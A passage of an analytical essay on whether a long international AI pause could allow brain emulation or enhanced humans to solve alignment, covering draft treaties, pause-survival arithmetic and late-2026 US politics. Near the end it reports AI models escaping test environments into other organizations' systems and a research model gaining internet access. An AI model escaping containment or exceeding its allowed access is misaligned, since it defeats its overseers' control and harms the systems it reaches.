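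A project could reduce this risk by developing microscopes and tracing software first and leaving the update rules until governments had shown that they could enforce the pause. But according to the memo, the update rules will probably be the main bottleneck, so postponing them would delay the emulation and require a longer pause.

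## Why the milestone could need a pause in AI development

Enhanced people can help make superintelligence safe only if they start work before somebody builds it. On most forecasts, they will be too late. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, while even optimistic forecasts put human brain emulation in the late 2040s. If both are roughly right, the proposal works only if somebody pauses AI development in the meantime.

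Carlsmith says a pause "could well be necessary" insofar as emulation takes a long time to develop. Someone who expects AI progress to stall for 30 years, or emulations to arrive within five years, has no such reason to think a pause is needed.

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement can't run alongside AI development, because enhanced people would lose a race against the AI companies. They would therefore shut down frontier AI before enhancing people. They would also welcome allies who dislike enhancement, because they say the argument over whether to ban or subsidize it can wait until the immediate danger has passed.

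### What the pause proposals ask for

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) made its main policy goal an international halt that would last until humanity's understanding of AI had "drastically changed". If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

A full draft agreement followed in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. Owners of more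 than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a secret training run on a small cluster would be very slow.

The agreement has no end date, and its designers expect it might last decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could always end a long pause early. The suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a multi-year record of solving problems, agreement among experts about which methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Enhanced researchers are not among the conditions. The agreement would give MIRI's leaders time for their plan, but governments could sign it without believing in enhancement.

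*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, begins with national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its second phase adds international bodies to keep those rules from failing because of rivalry between states, and its third uses the time to develop a science of controllable AI.

A more modest plan from July 2026 has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. That is more a slowdown than a pause, and it would end well before the late 2040s.

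### How long each route would need

At today's pace, the wait for enhanced people would last decades. Counting from 2027, the wait for a brain emulation is about 20 years on Schons's optimistic date and 98 years on the median neuroscientist's. For genetically enhanced children, it is 20 to 33 years, depending on the method. Enhanced people of either kind would then need time to solve the problem, so the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* could run out just as the first of them started work.

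Governments could instead let AI advance until it could do most of the neuroscience, and stop it there. The sceptical 2026 memo on brain emulation estimates how long the remaining work would take. Some of that work is slow for physical reasons, no matter how capable the AI is. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue for the microscope takes several weeks. The main steps must also happen in order. A mouse emulation means little until scientists have some of the update rules, and nobody should scan a person until the mouse emulation works.

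The memo's estimate for the total is about six months, provided that computer simulations can supply most of the update rules, everything works the first time and around $10 billion is spent on equipment. More than a year is more likely, and a cautious team might add a stage with monkeys. Money can shorten only some of this work. Finishing the human scan in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000.

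Even then, the first emulation would only be ready to start. Five months of supervised running would reveal some of the slower faults. If a team then needed ten years of experience to solve the alignment problem, that would take two calendar years at five times human speed. With a year to build the emulation, the total is 41 months, or about 3.4 years. The ten years is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably want more, but the total is still far below 20 years.

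But a late pause starts from a much worse position. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains an AI that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it and for what, as well as limit training. By then they would also have more chips to find, and perhaps secret state facilities. An AI that can do most of the work of a neuroscience institute can probably also do a lot of AI research, so a pause late enough to give emulation this much help would almost certainly start after the point where Scher and colleagues want to stop.

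### Using a narrow AI to build emulations

Carlsmith suggests that developers could get around this by building a narrow "scientist AI", capable in only a few fields, and using it to reach emulation or another kind of enhanced human labor.

MIRI's proposals leave some room for this. In the *Summary* of another of its governance reports, MIRI expects narrow AI to keep helping with biological and medical problems during a long moratorium. Under the 2025 draft, the agreement's technical body could authorize special training runs, for example for medical purposes. People could also keep using models that already existed, so a pause that began in 2028 would leave scientists with better AI assistants than one that began today. Adapting one of these models to neuroscience would count as post-training, which the draft limits to 10²³ operations.

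Narrow AI is probably enough for scanning, since tracing a neuron through a stack of images is a well-defined task that software already does fairly well. The update rules are harder, because somebody has to choose the experiments, interpret the results and perhaps invent much faster ways to simulate molecules. The memo's author thinks this will take something close to AGI, and an AI that could invent those methods might be close to one that could invent better ways to train AI. So a scientist AI that was narrow enough to be safe would help most with scanning, the easier half of the project.

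### The odds that a pause lasts

A simple model shows why the length matters so much. Suppose a pause has the same chance h of collapsing in every year. It survives a very short time t with probability 1 − ht. Multiplying these probabilities together over T years gives

P = e^(−hT)

The average pause then lasts 1/h years. With h at 5 percent, the average is 20 years, but a pause has only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long, because a few very long pauses pull the average up.

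| Pause needed | What it would allow | h = 2% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Building an emulation with very capable AI | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 3.4 years | The same, plus supervision and ten years of experience for the emulated team | 93% | 84% | 71% |
| 20 years | A generic emulation on Schons's optimistic date, or adults from embryos chosen now | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| 33 years | Strongly enhanced people by 2060 | 52% | 19% | 4% |
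| 98 years | Emulation on the median neuroscientist's date | 14% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |

A late pause of 3.4 years could be almost six times as likely to collapse in any given year as an early pause of 20 years and still be as likely to last its full length. But the yearly risk may be even higher than that. Any government or company that broke the rules during a late pause could be months from superintelligence, so the temptation to cheat would be much stronger, as would the fear that someone else already had.

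A constant h is also unrealistic. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, members would hold a review conference every three years, and the United States and China would initially have to agree on every major decision. The risk would presumably peak around those reviews and after changes of government. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, so an emulation project that was already well under way might have time to finish. However, a state that planned to cheat would be unlikely to give notice.

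The yearly risk could also rise as the pause went on. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three every year. If that continued for ten years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 1.7 × 10¹⁹, or about five hours on one H100. No inspector could find every such machine. They therefore propose restricting research as well as chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

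Enhancement might reduce the risk a little. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on If Anyone Builds It that smarter people would also be better at designing treaties, policies and professional rules. But that help would probably matter most in the first years of a pause, before any enhanced people exist.

### What it is worth to have emulations sooner

The memo's author applies the same model to a practical question, which is whether donors should pay for emulation research now. The author sees no role for emulations if AI development simply continues, and so considers a late pause in which they take T months to build. Money spent beforehand makes them arrive Δ months earlier. That helps only if the pause would have lasted about T months and then collapsed during the next Δ. For small Δ, the chance of this is roughly

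V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

where h is now the chance of collapse per month. If h is very small, the pause holds and the emulations arrive in time anyway. If h is very large, the pause collapses long before they are ready. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = 1/T as the most favorable case, and then

V = Δ/(eT)

If a 12-month project is shortened by 0.3 months (nine days), V is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent. Extra speed can be worth at most 37 percent of the fraction by which it shortens the project.

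The author thinks 0.3 percent is more realistic, since h is unlikely to have the ideal value. The author also guesses that there is a 1 percent chance that the world adopts a pause and emulations turn out to be useful in it, and that having them before the pause collapses would then cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. By the same method, smaller grants reduce risk more per dollar, since $10 million buys about half as much risk reduction as $100 million, and $1 billion buys less than twice as much.

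The algebra is sound, but the inputs are weak. The 0.3 months comes from a guess that the field's work in the ten years before AGI, costing about $600 million, will save two months afterwards, and that an extra $100 million will save about 15 percent as much. The author expects the update rules to be the bottleneck and thinks nobody can make much progress on them without near-AGI. Yet the same memo estimates that a million measurements on cultured neurons would cost about $100 million and take about a year with existing laboratory methods. If doing those early saved three months, the ceiling would be 9 percent, ten times higher. However, a very capable AI might choose different measurements.

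The estimate is also too generous because it counts emulations as arriving in time even if they arrive the day before the pause collapses, which would leave them no time to do useful work. If they needed another 29 months for supervision and research, the pause would have to last 41 months, and the ceiling would fall to about 0.27 percent.

The most disputable input is the 1 percent chance that a pause happens and emulations help. If the chance were 10 percent, the whole benefit would be ten times larger. The method also assumes that the pause and the project are independent, but governments might hold a pause longer if they could see a way out of it. It barely covers an early pause. If a donor could shorten a 20-year project by a full year, the ceiling would be 1.8 percent, twice the memo's figure.

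### Whether governments could hold a pause for that long

Twenty years is a long time for rival states to give up something each believes would make it stronger. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

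In the memo's best case, where nothing goes wrong, an emulation project takes six months. A couple of years would probably be enough time to build an emulation, but not for the emulated researchers to finish their work. Even the fast route therefore seems to need a nearly worldwide pause.

MIRI answers that political will often looks impossible until a crisis or near miss creates it. It also proposes that the United States and China start small, first promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warning each other before large training runs, and only later negotiating limits. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, thinks people give up on verification too quickly. His options include chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power. Racing to superintelligence is also dangerous, because a country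 that expected to lose might attack before its rival finished.

These are good replies to the claims that a pause could never start or be verified. They are less convincing about how long a pause could last. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of MIRI's main models, has lasted since 1970, which is encouraging. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built them too. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, acknowledges that even one such failure would be too many for a superintelligence treaty.

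### Whether a world that can pause needs emulations

Governments that could pause AI development for 20 years could instead use the time to fund ordinary alignment research on a much larger scale, bring in AI researchers slowly and carefully, or decide to do without superintelligence. A commenter on *New report*, which announced MIRI's draft agreement, is sympathetic to pausing until uploads or enhanced people exist. But they think the agreement lacks a good exit plan, because it would slow practical safety work on the kinds of AI that companies build now. They would let development resume once developers could make a credible case that they could control their systems.

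Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that extra time is of limited use if unenhanced people can't solve the problem. They describe enhancement as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, but they don't want humanity to rely on it alone.

The survival model gives another reason to want a way out of the pause. If a pause has any fixed chance of collapsing each year, however small, it will eventually end. At 5 percent a year, there is a 63 percent chance that it ends within 20 years. Emulation is one way to use that time, but it isn't obviously the quickest. In an early pause, ordinary researchers would have a head start of at least 20 years over emulations. In a late pause, AI systems that people had learned to trust could do the same research for far less money. Emulations matter most if the pause holds, ordinary research fails and nobody can build a trustworthy AI researcher.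 That combination is possible, but much narrower than the case of a pause alone.

A long pause also means more deaths if superintelligence would have saved lives. Bostrom makes this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, as people always have. About 60 million people die each year. In the extreme case where a safe superintelligence would have ended death at once, a 20-year delay would lead to 1.2 billion deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 15 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, someone who put the risk at 10 percent could reasonably oppose a 20-year pause, even if it removed the risk completely. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a long delay to avoid a much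 smaller risk.

### Rules that cover brain-inspired AI

A pause aimed only at today's methods would push researchers towards others. Scher and colleagues expect alternatives to deep learning to need much less computing power, and they admit that their proposed agreement would fail if such an alternative succeeded. Their draft therefore restricts research that would sharply reduce the computing power needed for powerful AI. The restrictions could be extended to other approaches, presumably including those copied from the brain. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

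Byrnes doubts that governments would ever police researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. Byrnes compares this to basic research on cheap ways to enrich uranium, and says that such research is legal everywhere and that it is nobody's job to check it. That seems too strong, because under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which MIRI cites, some nuclear information is secret from the moment somebody produces it. But nuclear weapons research needs rare materials and large facilities, while a new learning algorithm may need only a laptop. Byrnes also expects researchers working on new kinds of AI to sincerely present them as safer than language models, and to persuade regulators.

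Rules broad enough to cover brain-inspired AI could easily cover emulations too. The annotated draft treaty defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which describes an emulated person fairly well. It defines training as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by a learning method, and a lawyer could argue that this includes the changes in an emulation's synapses as it learns. At 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the emulation would pass 10²⁴ operations in 19 days. Yudkowsky and Soares surely don't want to ban emulations, since they hope emulated people will solve the problem. An exemption would be easy to write, but it would be harder to stop an AI company from using it by calling its own brain-inspired system an emulation.

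### The politics in late 2026

The same difficulty has already come up in American legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office pointed to recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill.

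The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The pause has no fixed length. MIRI wants a halt that eventually ends, and has said it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If a court decided that an emulation was an AI system, a faithful copy of an ordinary person would meet that definition, and the agency would have to supervise its destruction. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a slightly different definition from the sponsors, in which the AI "exceeds" human performance across most domains. That definition would cover an enhanced emulation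 but not an ordinary one.

In September the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but in November the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Casar has since named a narrower ban as a priority for the new Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). This ban would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It might suit a late pause well, since scientists could keep using capable AI for neuroscience.

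Trump is the main obstacle in Washington. In September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", though apparently without knowing that the word means something different from AI in general. He sounded more flexible in early November, accepting guardrails that didn't leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, which is too late for an early pause if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

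Companies have voluntarily paused AI work, but only briefly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI showed that a leading company can stop its most important work when something goes wrong. But the pause in *A Narrow Path* would have to apply to everyone and last more than 600 times as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause.
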